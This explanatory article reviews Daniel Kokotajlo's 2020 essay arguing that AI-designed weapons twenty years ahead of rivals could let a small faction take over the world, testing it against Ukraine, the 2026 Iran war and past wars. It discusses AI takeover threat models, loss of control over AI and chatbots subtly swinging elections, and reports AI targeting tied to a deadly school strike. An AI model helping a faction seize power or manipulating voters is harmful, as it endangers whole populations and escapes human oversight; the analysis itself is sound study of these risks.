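# Daniel Kokotajlo's "What a 20-year-lead in military tech might look like" (2020)

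## What the post claims

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What a 20-year-lead in military tech might look like* on 29 July 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum mostly about reasoning and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The essay lists technologies that he expected to matter in a conventional war around 2040, meaning a war between organised armed forces without nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He argues that if AI gave one side those technologies long before anyone else had them, that side would have an extremely large advantage, possibly large enough for a small group to take over the world.

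Kokotajlo left a doctorate in philosophy to join AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI will develop. In 2020 he moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London organisation that works on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale. He worked in OpenAI's governance division from 2022 to 2024 and writes in his profile that he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, which cost him millions of dollars in equity, according to a 2025 interview by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He now runs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In 2026, Semafor reported, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, urging the United States and China to pause frontier AI research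 together for a time.

The post was a minor piece for Kokotajlo. The research list in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* includes three of his other posts from 2020 but not this one. He also left it out of *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, a sequence of his writing on AI takeover, meaning AI systems gaining control of the world at people's expense.

He claimed no authority on weapons either. He wrote that anyone who thought his lack of official expertise was a reason to ignore the list was probably right. He guessed that if he became an expert he would delete a third of the entries and add about as many new ones. Three people with relevant expertise had seen a draft, but he does not name them or report what they thought of it. When a reader complained that he had cited nothing, he answered that the post was "just a dump of my thoughts", not research.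 Kokotajlo's *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (2020), from six weeks earlier, was a similar brainstorm of ways the world might change before AGI arrives, meant as a list people could check their reasoning against.

The post looks ahead from 2020 to about 2040. Kokotajlo occasionally uses the Second World War as an illustration, but he doesn't compare past armies or measure past leads, so the post gives no evidence that a twenty-year lead in technology wins wars. The historical comparison behind the idea is in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which Kokotajlo published on 23 August 2019.

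### The argument

Kokotajlo states the argument in a single paragraph near the top and does not number its premises. Written out, there are four:

1. AI that is good at designing technology, without being "godlike", could deliver quickly what human engineers would need twenty years to develop.
2. The technologies on the list show what a gap of that size contains.
3. Against a force that lacks them, the gap is an extremely large advantage.
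4. That advantage might enable a small group to take over the world, "conquistador-style".

Kokotajlo's AI invents nothing that people could not have invented by 2040, but it gets there sooner. He calls the resulting gap "small", only twenty years by human standards, and argues that it could be decisive. This was worth arguing in 2020 because much of the worry about AI takeover had centred on a hard takeoff, which Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, describes as an AI growing to superhuman intelligence within a relatively short time, after which humans can no longer control it. People who find that picture implausible tend to dismiss the danger of takeover too. If Kokotajlo is right, doubting superintelligence is not enough reason to do so.

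In the comments, a reader guessed that nearly everything on the list was only a few years of development away. Kokotajlo replied that all of it might take 5 to 10 years if Elon Musk were in charge and had a hundred billion dollars, and that it would take less than one year with "advanced-but-not-godlike AI". By these estimates, money and determination alone would shorten the twenty years by a factor of two to four, and AI would shorten them by a factor of more than twenty. He gives no calculation for either estimate, so both are best read as his opinion.

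Another reader objected that an AI ten times as smart and innovative as Musk would have to be godlike, and that any system able to make that much progress on weapons could surely improve itself to superintelligence. Kokotajlo answered that he meant an AI *less* smart and innovative than Musk. He pointed out that Musk has one brain, which thinks for perhaps eighteen hours a day, and that the people under him do the vast majority of the thinking. He argued that an AI would outpace any such team if it reasoned about as well as a pretty good engineer, but much faster, and could be copied cheaply.

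That answers half of the objection, but not the half about bootstrapping. A workforce that could do twenty years of weapons engineering in a year could presumably also do a lot of AI research in that time. This doesn't undermine Kokotajlo's argument, because better AI would only widen the gap, but it does suggest that the "good but not godlike" stage might be short.

Kokotajlo describes an AI that is good at *designing* things, but an army also needs factories to mass-produce the designs and soldiers trained to use the products. His under-one-year figure makes no separate allowance for production or training, and it is much easier to believe for prototypes than for an equipped force.

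The list runs from command and control (how a force gathers information, makes decisions and directs its units) through computer-aimed guns, drones and cheap rockets to 3D printers, lasers and exoskeletons. It is meant to show what a twenty-year lead might consist of. When a critic pointed to omissions, Kokotajlo replied that he had set out to describe a lead, and that "What military conflicts will look like in 20 years" would have been a different post. Individual mistakes therefore don't weaken the argument much, since the lead would be about as large if lasers came to nothing and something he hadn't thought of took their place.

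Kokotajlo's argument holds up less well if technology changes slowly across the board. One commenter wrote that people in 2000 had made very similar predictions about the military of 2020, that little had changed, and that even less would change by 2040. If so, a twenty-year lead would be worth little. Someone replied that such forecasts tend to be right about what is possible but wrong about how long it takes. The example was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 1999 predictions for 2009 were, in the replier's judgement, mostly wrong for that year but almost entirely correct for 2019. In that case, Kokotajlo's list might represent thirty years of human work, and his premise would need a longer lead and an AI that does somewhat more work.

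Kokotajlo is less confident about the last step. He writes that the gap *would* translate into an extremely large advantage, and that this advantage is *possibly* enough for a takeover. The word "conquistador-style" alludes to the Spanish expeditions of the sixteenth century, in which a few hundred men brought down empires with the help of local allies. He argues for this comparison elsewhere, not in this post.

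### Two ways to be twenty years ahead

Kokotajlo describes two situations and expects the same result from both. In one, a single corporation or nation acquires AI that vastly speeds up its own research. In the other, the world is full of AI systems and one faction's systems are the equivalent of twenty human years ahead of the rest.

The two differ in a way that the phrase "twenty-year lead" hides. A technology lead, in years, is how long a rival would need, at its own pace, to reach the technology the leader has now. When one actor alone has the AI, its rivals are still working at human speed and need the full twenty years. When everyone has AI, the rivals are moving fast too, and the lead on the calendar is much shorter than the technology in it would suggest:

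lead on the calendar = human-years of technology in the gap ÷ the rivals' speed-up over human pace

If the rivals innovate ten times faster than people do now, a gap of twenty years at today's pace lasts two calendar years. If they innovate a hundred times faster, it lasts about ten weeks.

That range of speeds comes from the idea of a soft takeoff, a transition to advanced AI that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. Kokotajlo borrowed that description from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, in 2019. He made the same kind of conversion then, turning a 30-year lead in the industrial era into a lead of 0.3 to 3 years.

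If only one actor has the AI, it can take years to build weapons and choose when to act, as long as nobody copies or steals the system. If rivals also have AI, the leader has to manufacture the weapons, deploy them and win before the others field the same things, perhaps within a season. The second situation looks much harder to exploit, but Kokotajlo writes "in either case" without addressing the difference.

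### From better weapons to control of the world

The endpoint of the argument is known as a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala takes the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described it as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for complete world domination. The term refers to a capability, so a faction could have such an advantage and never use it, out of caution or moral scruples, or try to use it and fail through bad luck.

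An "extremely large advantage" in a conventional war falls short of controlling the world. Four stages are easy to confuse: having better weapons, winning a battle, winning a war, and controlling the world. The outcome of a battle depends not only on weapons but also on terrain, numbers and how skillfully each side uses what it has. To win a war, a side has to make its enemy stop fighting, which may take many battles or may not follow from winning battles at all. To control the world, it has to do this to every power that could resist, or get them to submit without a fight, and then stay in control.

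Kokotajlo goes into the most detail on how the weapons would affect battles. He imagines, for instance, infantry with computer-aimed rifles pinning down a larger force whose soldiers dare not raise their heads, and adds that the fight would be much closer if both sides had such rifles. These are reasonable thought experiments about single engagements, but he offers no war game or trial to support them.

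Kokotajlo says less about winning wars. He claims that a side far ahead in surveillance could make insurgency impossible in the regions it occupied, because its cameras would track everything that moved. A commenter replied that destroying the enemy had long since stopped being the hard part for Western armies, which kept failing to build a stable state afterward. Kokotajlo agreed with much of this but thought the commenter was too quick to generalize to all modern war.

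Kokotajlo's focus on conventional war leaves out nuclear weapons, the most obvious obstacle to the final step of controlling the world. He concedes that an enemy might mistake troop-carrying rockets for a nuclear strike and retaliate in kind. He proposes either using the rockets only against countries without nuclear weapons or launching them one at a time, so that the enemy could wait and see. Avoiding nuclear-armed enemies makes sense in a limited war, but it wouldn't help someone who means to rule the world, because those countries would have to give way.

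### The limits Kokotajlo set

In parentheses directly after the argument, Kokotajlo wrote that he did think AI takeover probable, but that "persuasion/politics/ideology is by far the most likely method", with war much less likely. The post therefore describes a route to takeover that he thought possible but did not expect anyone to take. Rejecting the military argument would remove only a small part of his reason for worry.

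When a commenter remarked that robots and language models were bringing the world uncomfortably close to a Terminator-like scenario, Kokotajlo replied that he had not even thought of an AI turning existing weapons on people. He had pictured a faction of humans and AI together, "either humans with an AI servant, or humans with an AI leader", getting the new technology before the rest of the world. He considered this substantially more likely than a war of machines against people, but added that perhaps he should revisit that view. In his scenario, people are on both sides of the war, and the weapons are dangerous partly because they reliably obey their owners.

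His order of concern was similar in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He ranks loss of control over AI as the gravest problem and concentration of power next, ahead of a third world war. He starts his account of how power would concentrate with one to three companies taking over the world's jobs and with chatbots whose slight biases could swing elections undetected. He brings in armies of robots commanded by a superintelligence only at the end.

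## The technologies on the list and what happened to them

Kokotajlo's list has seven entries. He thought advances in command and control would matter more than everything else combined, wrote the most about armed robots, and expected little from lasers and exoskeletons. Militaries have since used many of the listed technologies in two large wars: Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, and the war the United States and Israel launched against Iran in February 2026.

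### Command and control

Guided weapons can already destroy almost any target once someone knows where it will be, so Kokotajlo argued that winning depends mostly on finding the enemy first. He expected satellites, spy drones and other sensors to collect far more data than human analysts could read. AI would combine the data, find patterns and make some of the decisions immediately. A force that was far behind would be "swinging blind punches", firing missiles at empty ground and marching into ambushes. He also put personalised propaganda in the same category.

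In Ukraine much of this depends on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In *How Ukraine Built a War Fighting State* (July 2026), Vernon counts it among the most important technologies for both sides. The signal is hard to jam or trace, and it carries live video from drones to commanders, who can call in strikes much sooner. In early 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX blocked the terminals that Russian units had been using. The Russians fell back on wifi repeaters, which still work, but much less well, and Vernon thinks the change gave Ukraine a large tactical advantage.

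The Iran war came closer to the speed Kokotajlo had in mind. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's supreme leader, and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, intelligence and command software built on Palantir's technology. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) also credits AI with speeding up the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

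The campaign did not bring victory, and almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power had failed yet again, even with AI's help. The campaign is good evidence that finding and hitting targets faster does not by itself make an enemy give up. It is weaker evidence against Kokotajlo, because he imagined command and control guiding a whole force, including troops who occupy territory.

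Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made American targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. In the worst known case, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the opening day. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*.

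AI's share of the blame is disputed. Early reports blamed outdated targeting data. Torpey relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review described a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus says he believes a person made the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. By then US Central Command had tightened its procedures and was using more AI to check its intelligence, though the military had not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

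These accounts could all be partly true, since software can recommend a target from old data and an officer can then approve it. Kokotajlo wrote about what a commander gains by processing information faster, but he did not consider that a faster system also acts sooner on wrong information.

### Aimbots

Kokotajlo's "aimbot" is a gun that a computer aims, fires, or both. He pointed out that soldiers in war spray most of their bullets towards the enemy without aiming, to keep heads down while their own side moves. Infantry with aimbots could pin the enemy down from behind cover with single, accurate shots, and the enemy might stay pinned even after the shooters had left. He compared such a force to a basilisk because it would paralyse whatever came into its line of sight.

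Something like that paralysis now exists in Ukraine, but drones cause it. Vernon describes soldiers hiding in tree lines in groups of two to four, because trenches protect them poorly against attack from above. Russian military bloggers estimate that a soldier who reaches certain parts of the front survives 20 to 35 minutes on average, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026). This is a guess about the worst sectors, but it fits Kokotajlo's claim that a rifleman would rarely shoot down more than one attacking drone before the rest arrived.

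Aimbots have mattered much less than Kokotajlo expected. A few months after publishing, he added a note that one had apparently killed an Iranian nuclear scientist, which is evidence that such guns work but not much evidence of how useful they are in battle. He also thought they would "help enormously" against drones, but Ukraine now relies mainly on small interceptor drones to stop the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. Vernon credits these interceptors with more kills than guns and missiles.

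### Battle bots

The entry on armed robots has held up best. Kokotajlo argued that for the cost of putting one soldier in the field, an army could deliver dozens or perhaps thousands of armed robots, and that the most important kind would be small flying drones that explode on their targets. He assumed a price of $10,000 per drone, which he called conservative. At that price, a thousand drones would cost $10 million, which he estimated was about the price of a tank, and 200 would cost as much as a $2 million cruise missile.

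The arithmetic is right, but the assumed price was far too high. Kokotajlo later noted that Ukraine's FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, cost less than $1,000 each. At that price, $10 million buys more than 10,000. Ukrainian officials said the country made over a million in 2024, and Vernon expects almost 7 million in 2026.

In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, who chaired the defence and intelligence committee in Ukraine's parliament, told *The New York Times* that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Rushton (2026), *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, reports a similar share in Ukrainian figures for September 2026, when drones accounted for 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return. Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, quotes a higher number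 from the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but he was counting strikes, not casualties.

All of these numbers come from one side in the war. Ukrainian units also earn points for kills they can confirm on video, and they spend the points on more drones and other equipment. Drones, unlike artillery, film their own hits, so the system may somewhat overstate their share. Only an enormous error would change the conclusion that drones now kill more people than any other weapon in the war.

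Drone swarms have not arrived. Kokotajlo pictured thousands of drones moving together and flattening everything in their path, or landing "like locusts" to wait for people to come out of hiding. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine are mostly remote-controlled and don't really cooperate. He expects swarms over the next several decades. Like Kokotajlo, he thinks the dramatic change will be more in command and control than in the aircraft, because software might coordinate 10,000 drones, which is more units than a human commander could direct individually.

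#### Trucks against tanks

Kokotajlo predicted that ordinary trucks full of drones would displace tanks as aircraft carriers had displaced battleships, partly because the trucks would be cheap and could pass for civilian traffic. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 drones from disguised trucks near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine said the attack hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. This was a one-off ambush, whereas Kokotajlo had imagined crews using the trucks routinely, catching returning drones, changing their batteries and sending them out again.

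He later compared one American Abrams tank, at about $6 million, with fifteen pickup trucks, each carrying a driver, a drone operator and 100 drones, and thought the trucks would win easily. The trucks would fit the same budget if the drones cost $1,000 each, since 1,500 of them would cost $1.5 million and leave $300,000 per truck for everything else. At $4,000 each, the drones would use up the whole $6 million, and one critic put the price of fibre-optic models, which trail a cable, at many thousands of dollars. One operator can fly only a handful of drones at a time, as the same critic pointed out, so the tank would face a few dozen at once rather than all 1,500.

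Another critic objected to the match because, he wrote, tanks have always lost to infantry of equal cost when they fight alone, and are useful alongside infantry and artillery, in breakthroughs and counter-attacks. Someone else proposed comparing five tanks plus $30 million of drones with $60 million of drones. Kokotajlo still favoured the all-drone force "by a lot", and said he would stop building new tanks more or less entirely.

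Events at the front support him so far. Rushton reports that the drone kill zone reaches 20 kilometres and that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. But neither army in Ukraine has been good at combining tanks with other forces, so a better-trained army might still use them successfully, as the critics hope. Vernon expects that armies will need both robots and small, one-man armoured carriers to get moving again, which would bring armour back in a different form.

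#### Big drones, boats and ground robots

Kokotajlo also imagined an "air occupation" by thousands of large missile-carrying drones circling over enemy territory. He wrote that the Pentagon could easily buy 10,000 Predators a year at $4 million each. That is possible, but "easily" overstates it. The drones alone would cost $40 billion a year, between 5 and 6% of the roughly $700 billion US defence budget in 2020, and missiles, fuel, maintenance and crews would add to that.

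No country has built such a fleet. The nearest equivalent is cheaper, one-way drones. Vernon says the biggest story of 2026 is strikes 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. Drones costing under $10,000 target trucks on roads, and larger ones target radars and air defences. The Russians have started moving supplies in guarded convoys and at night.

Kokotajlo was right about the effect of naval drones but wrong about the type. He expected swarms of small drone submarines to blockade coasts and ruin trade, but Ukraine uses explosive drone boats, some of which carry anti-aircraft missiles. Vernon considers Ukraine's victories at sea its most decisive. Russian warships barely leave port, and trade through Odesa is mostly back to normal. Kokotajlo also thought a modern country might make millions of bomb-carrying balloons, but these have had no comparable effect.

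Kokotajlo's "minitanks", gun turrets on wheels, are arriving later than he expected. Ground robots became common in 2025 and 2026, but mainly for carrying supplies and bringing back the wounded. The armed versions are much less mature. A robot may last only five or six trips and need several operators. Kokotajlo expected robots to take over transport because they would be cheaper and free up troops, but Ukraine adopted them because driving a truck near the front had become so deadly.

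### Starships, printers, lasers and exoskeletons

Kokotajlo expected Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, to cut the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of ten or more. Its owner could then destroy an enemy's satellites and launch swarms of its own to watch all of the enemy's territory in real time. He conceded that in space it is generally easier to destroy than to create. He was unsure, but suggested that swarms of armoured satellites might get around this if they lasted even half an hour and sent back valuable information. He also thought the rocket might carry cargo across the world in minutes, or even land troops and drones behind enemy lines with at most twenty minutes' warning.

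For that last use he put 50,000 drones of varying sizes into 50 tons, half of the rocket's load. That allows an average of one kilogram per drone, including the equipment that holds and releases them. Vernon says an FPV drone weighs a few pounds, so 20,000 to 30,000 is more realistic. That is still enough to terrorise a city, but without working swarm software each drone needs a pilot.

No army has used Starship to carry troops into war. Satellites have mattered about as much as Kokotajlo expected, but SpaceX built up Starlink with an older rocket. He later cited the battle of Antonov Airport, near Kyiv, as an example of why attackers want to seize airfields. But landing soldiers quickly behind enemy lines is of little use if nobody can support them. Russian troops landed at the airport by helicopter on the first day of the 2022 invasion, and Ukrainian resistance kept the Russians from flying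 in their planned reinforcements.

Kokotajlo expected 3D printers to become important in about ten years, or around 2030. He thought they would supply spare parts, arm insurgents who cannot easily smuggle weapons, and let armies change their equipment within days. In his example, the enemy hangs up nets against drones, and a day later the printers are producing net-cutters by the million. Both armies in the Ukraine war now cover supply roads with anti-drone nets, forming tunnels that run for kilometres. Kokotajlo has also noted many reports of printed drone parts and attachments.

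The pace of change in Ukraine is close to what Kokotajlo described, although changes take months rather than days, and 3D printers are only part of the reason. Vernon gives much of the credit to an online market where brigades use points they earn for kills to buy directly from dozens of competing drone makers. Interceptor drones went into mass production within months this way.

Kokotajlo doubted that lasers would beat simpler weapons, and in Ukraine interceptor drones have done the job he thought lasers might do. He expected exoskeletons to be mostly obsolete by the time they worked, because robots would be cheaper and wouldn't risk a soldier's life. Exoskeletons have had no noticeable effect on either war.

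### What readers thought he had missed

One commenter argued that a gun on the ground will always be cheaper or more powerful than a flying one, so a swarm attacking defences of equal cost is bound to lose. Kokotajlo agreed that defence is more cost-efficient, but replied that a defender has to spread its guns over everything worth protecting, while an attacker can send the whole swarm to one place. Another reader doubted his estimate that an automatic turret would stop only ten or so drones. Kokotajlo conceded that he had been picturing city streets, where drones appear seconds before impact, and that a turret in open country could probably shoot down far more.

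Both sides of that exchange can cite evidence from Ukraine. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, quotes the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, calling the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us". At that rate, twenty drones in an attack of a hundred would get through. Vernon writes that seven or eight hits on the critical units of an oil refinery can raise the repair time from hours to months. On the ground, however, drones have mostly helped the defender, because attackers have to move in the open while defenders can stay hidden. This matters for Kokotajlo's larger argument because a conqueror needs to advance.

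Another reader complained that the post ignored area denial, the use of weapons to make a place too dangerous for an enemy to enter. Kokotajlo admitted that he should have covered it, and added that he had considered writing about jamming and didn't know why he hadn't. Jamming is the most serious gap in the list, because interference with radio links and satellite navigation has shaped the drone war from the start, and resistance to it is a large part of why Starlink is so valuable.

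### A professional's forecast

The complaint that people in 2000 had made similar predictions for 2020, and that little had changed, can be partly tested because one of those forecasters, O'Hanlon, later graded himself. His 2000 book sorted 29 kinds of military technology by how fast he expected them to change and called only two, computer hardware and software, revolutionary. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, he concludes that he was right about those two and should have added robotics, which leaves 26 that had no revolution.

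That supports the sceptical commenter about most technologies, but not about computers and robots, which make up most of Kokotajlo's list. O'Hanlon's method was also much more careful. He started from the limits set by physics, read the research literature and took his estimates to experts, some of them at weapons laboratories. He covers 39 categories of technology for 2020 to 2040 and calls a technology "revolutionary" only if it will let armies do important things they cannot attempt today.

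His overall view is still close to Kokotajlo's. He thinks the two decades after 2020 may bring faster and more consequential change than the previous two, led by computers, robotics and AI. He thinks directed energy, including lasers, may play a supporting role, along with hypersonic missiles, which Kokotajlo left out.

They differ more over how computers affect the army that uses them. O'Hanlon writes that modern militaries carelessly built weaknesses into their own systems by depending on software that an enemy might attack. Kokotajlo treats cyber capability almost entirely as a benefit to whoever is ahead. The Russian units that lost Starlink had relied on a network that somebody else could switch off, and an army twenty years ahead in networking would have more to lose.

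O'Hanlon also found that inventions were easier to foresee than how armies would use them. Most of Kokotajlo's mistakes are of that sort. He expected submarines, robots with guns, and swarms, but militaries used drone boats, had robots carry supplies before guns, and relied on human pilots.

### Both sides have the drones

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that Kokotajlo chose technologies that matter. It cannot show how much of an advantage a one-sided lead in them would give, because Russia and Ukraine both have millions of drones and each copies what works for the other. Kokotajlo expected a much more balanced fight if both sides had the new weapons, so the deadlock on land neither confirms nor refutes his argument.

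The more lopsided cases support different conclusions. Sea drones let Ukraine, which had hardly any navy, drive a large Russian fleet into port, but this also meant Russia had few Ukrainian warships to attack in the same way. The United States had an enormous advantage over Iran in surveillance and targeting, and Iran kept fighting. Nobody has measured how many years ahead the leading side was in either case.

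Results differ widely even between units with similar equipment. Vernon estimates that the best combinations of drone and crew perform almost ten times as well as the worst, and he lists the operators' skill first among the causes. If skill makes that much difference, a lopsided result alone does not show what the technology contributed.

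## Whether twenty years of technology wins wars

Kokotajlo argued from history for the value of a lead in his 2019 post on soft takeoff, but the lead he considered there was thirty years rather than twenty. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910 on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. He asked readers to imagine the havoc the whole country would wreak if it were teleported back in time. He also claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the world of thirty years earlier.

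### An Elo rating for armies

On the Elo scale, a player's expected score depends only on D, the player's lead in rating points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If D is 400, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Kokotajlo rounds this to 90% and treats it as the chance of winning. He also rates the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which gives them a 15% chance of victory.

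War doesn't fit this scale well. Chess ratings come from many games played under the same rules, but great powers seldom fight each other, and nobody can replay 1941 to see how often the Axis would have won. The scale also puts everyone in a single ranking, whereas an army's strength depends on where it fights and what it is trying to do. The United States failed to defeat a much poorer enemy in eight years of combat in Vietnam, but in 1991 it and its allies routed Iraq's army in a four-day ground war. Even the same army may be almost certain to hold its own border and have no chance of occupying its neighbour.

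The ratings are therefore best read as a vivid statement of a hunch. Kokotajlo said he was no historian but felt fairly confident, and he gave examples. He wrote that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years, meaning roughly that one new ship could beat all the old ones together. He thought that in a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, the newer side would be limited only by its ammunition. He also argued that any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

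The ships and aircraft are better evidence about battles than about conquest. An ironclad that wins every fight still needs coal and can be in only one place at a time. A commenter raised a similar problem with the teleported Germany, which depended on imports that the world of 1910 could not supply. Kokotajlo replied that it would conquer western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganise within a year or two and conquer the world then. The commenter answered that Germany had started the war without enough reserves of fuel and munitions, and that the industry of 1910 could not make up the shortfall, so the tanks would run out of petrol. Kokotajlo conceded that this might be right.

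### Two twenty-year gaps

Kokotajlo does not work through a twenty-year gap in detail in either of his posts. Neither post compares the military technology of 1918 with that of 1938, or that of 1945 with that of 1965, but these comparisons suggest that the value of a twenty-year lead varies greatly.

The air forces of 1938 would have easily defeated those of 1918. The Sopwith Camel, a leading British fighter of 1918, flew at about 115 miles per hour and had two machine guns. The Spitfire, which entered service in August 1938, could reach about 360 miles per hour and had eight. Nobody had radar in 1918, but by the autumn of 1938 Britain's first coastal radar stations could detect bombers far out over the sea.

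The gap was smaller on land. Britain's Mark V tank of 1918 moved at less than 5 miles per hour, and its crew relied largely on runners and pigeons to send messages. Germany's Panzer IV of 1938 could reach about 25 miles per hour and had a radio. But its armour was at most 30 millimetres thick, and a field gun from 1918 could have pierced it. Infantry rifles had hardly changed. At sea, the battleship *Warspite*, which had fought at Jutland in 1916, had been rebuilt and was still among the Royal Navy's most important ships.

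The 1918 army's size could also have outweighed the 1938 army's newer equipment. The US Army had nearly four million soldiers at the end of 1918 and about 185,000 in 1938, a ratio of about twenty to one.

Between 1945 and 1965, the biggest change was in nuclear weapons and the missiles that carried them. The United States had only a couple of nuclear bombs at the end of 1945 and about 31,000 warheads by 1965. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and Germany's V-2 rocket had a range of about 200 miles. The Minuteman missile of 1965 could carry a warhead with the force of roughly a million tons of TNT more than 5,000 miles. The United States of 1965 could have destroyed every major city of 1945 in a day. That fits Kokotajlo's 2019 claim very well, but his 2020 list leaves these weapons out.

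Without them the gap is still large, but numbers matter again. The F-4 Phantom of 1965 flew at about 1,400 miles per hour, three times as fast as the P-51 Mustang of 1945, and carried up to eight guided missiles. But American factories built about 96,000 aircraft of all types in 1944 alone, and only about 5,200 Phantoms were ever made. Each Phantom would have had to shoot down eighteen aircraft to cancel out that year's production, so running out of ammunition would be a serious problem.

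Newer machines also sometimes lose to older ones. In June 1965, American Skyraiders, propeller aircraft whose prototype had flown in March 1945, shot down a MiG-17 jet over Vietnam. The American M60 tank of the 1960s could destroy most tanks of 1945 from more than a mile away, but Israel won battles in 1967 with Second World War Shermans that it had fitted with newer guns.

A twenty-year lead seems to matter most when a kind of machine is new and improving quickly, as aircraft were between the wars. Kokotajlo thought such a lead would probably matter more today than in 1900. A reader answered that it should matter less if technological progress has slowed. Each may be right about different weapons, since drones have changed far more in recent years than tanks have.

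There are now better ways to measure past leads than picking examples. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* records when each state adopted 29 arms technologies. The dates could show how far one country trailed another, but not how many weapons it had or how well its troops used them. A country that could buy a weapon abroad was also never as far behind as its own industry.

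### The Gulf War

The real war cited most often in this argument is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner cites it as evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. He writes that the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks, even though Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. He credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights, none of them "godlike". He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give an equally decisive advantage.

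Some of these figures make Iraq look stronger than it was. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, estimates that probably no more than a few thousand Iraqi soldiers died, and notes that one standard reference ranked Iraq's military sixth at best. The US command believed there were 545,000 Iraqi troops in the theatre, but a study for the US Air Force later put the number at no more than 336,000 when the war began. The coalition had up to 795,000. The remnants of one Iraqi company surrendered to a newspaper reporter, and Mueller thinks low morale and terrible leadership mattered far more than American technology.

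Aschenbrenner doesn't explain where the 20 to 30 years come from, and American equipment varied too much for a single number to fit. Some units had the newest tanks in the world, but the Marines fought mainly in M60A1s, a 1960s design older than Iraq's best tank, the Soviet-made T-72.

The coalition's low losses still need explaining. Malkasian recalled at a 2021 forum on war history that they had seemed to signal a revolution in warfare, in which new technology would win wars with far fewer losses. Stephen Biddle, then an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, disputes that view in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He counts 240 coalition deaths, fewer than one for every 3,000 soldiers. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its lopsided victory of 1967, and most published forecasts of coalition losses had been more than ten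 times too high.

Biddle argues that better technology alone cannot explain this. The Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, despite having older equipment. In hundreds of exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with the latest tanks usually lost to a highly trained opposing force that simulated T-72s. He also does not think the Iraqis simply refused to fight. About 2,000 of their tanks survived the bombing, and the elite Republican Guard shot back and counterattacked.

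Poor Iraqi skill doesn't explain the coalition's low losses by itself either, because earlier armies had been just as badly outclassed and had still inflicted heavier losses on the winners. Biddle therefore attributes the low losses to an interaction between technology and skill. Advanced weapons made mistakes much more damaging, the Iraqis made many, and the coalition's troops were skilled enough to exploit them.

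### Replaying 73 Easting

Biddle tested this idea on the battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops drove through a sandstorm into a Republican Guard brigade. By Biddle's count, the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles and destroyed one American vehicle. The US military and the Institute for Defense Analyses had reconstructed the battle in unusual detail, down to individual vehicles, so analysts could rerun it in a computer simulation called Janus, changing one thing at a time.

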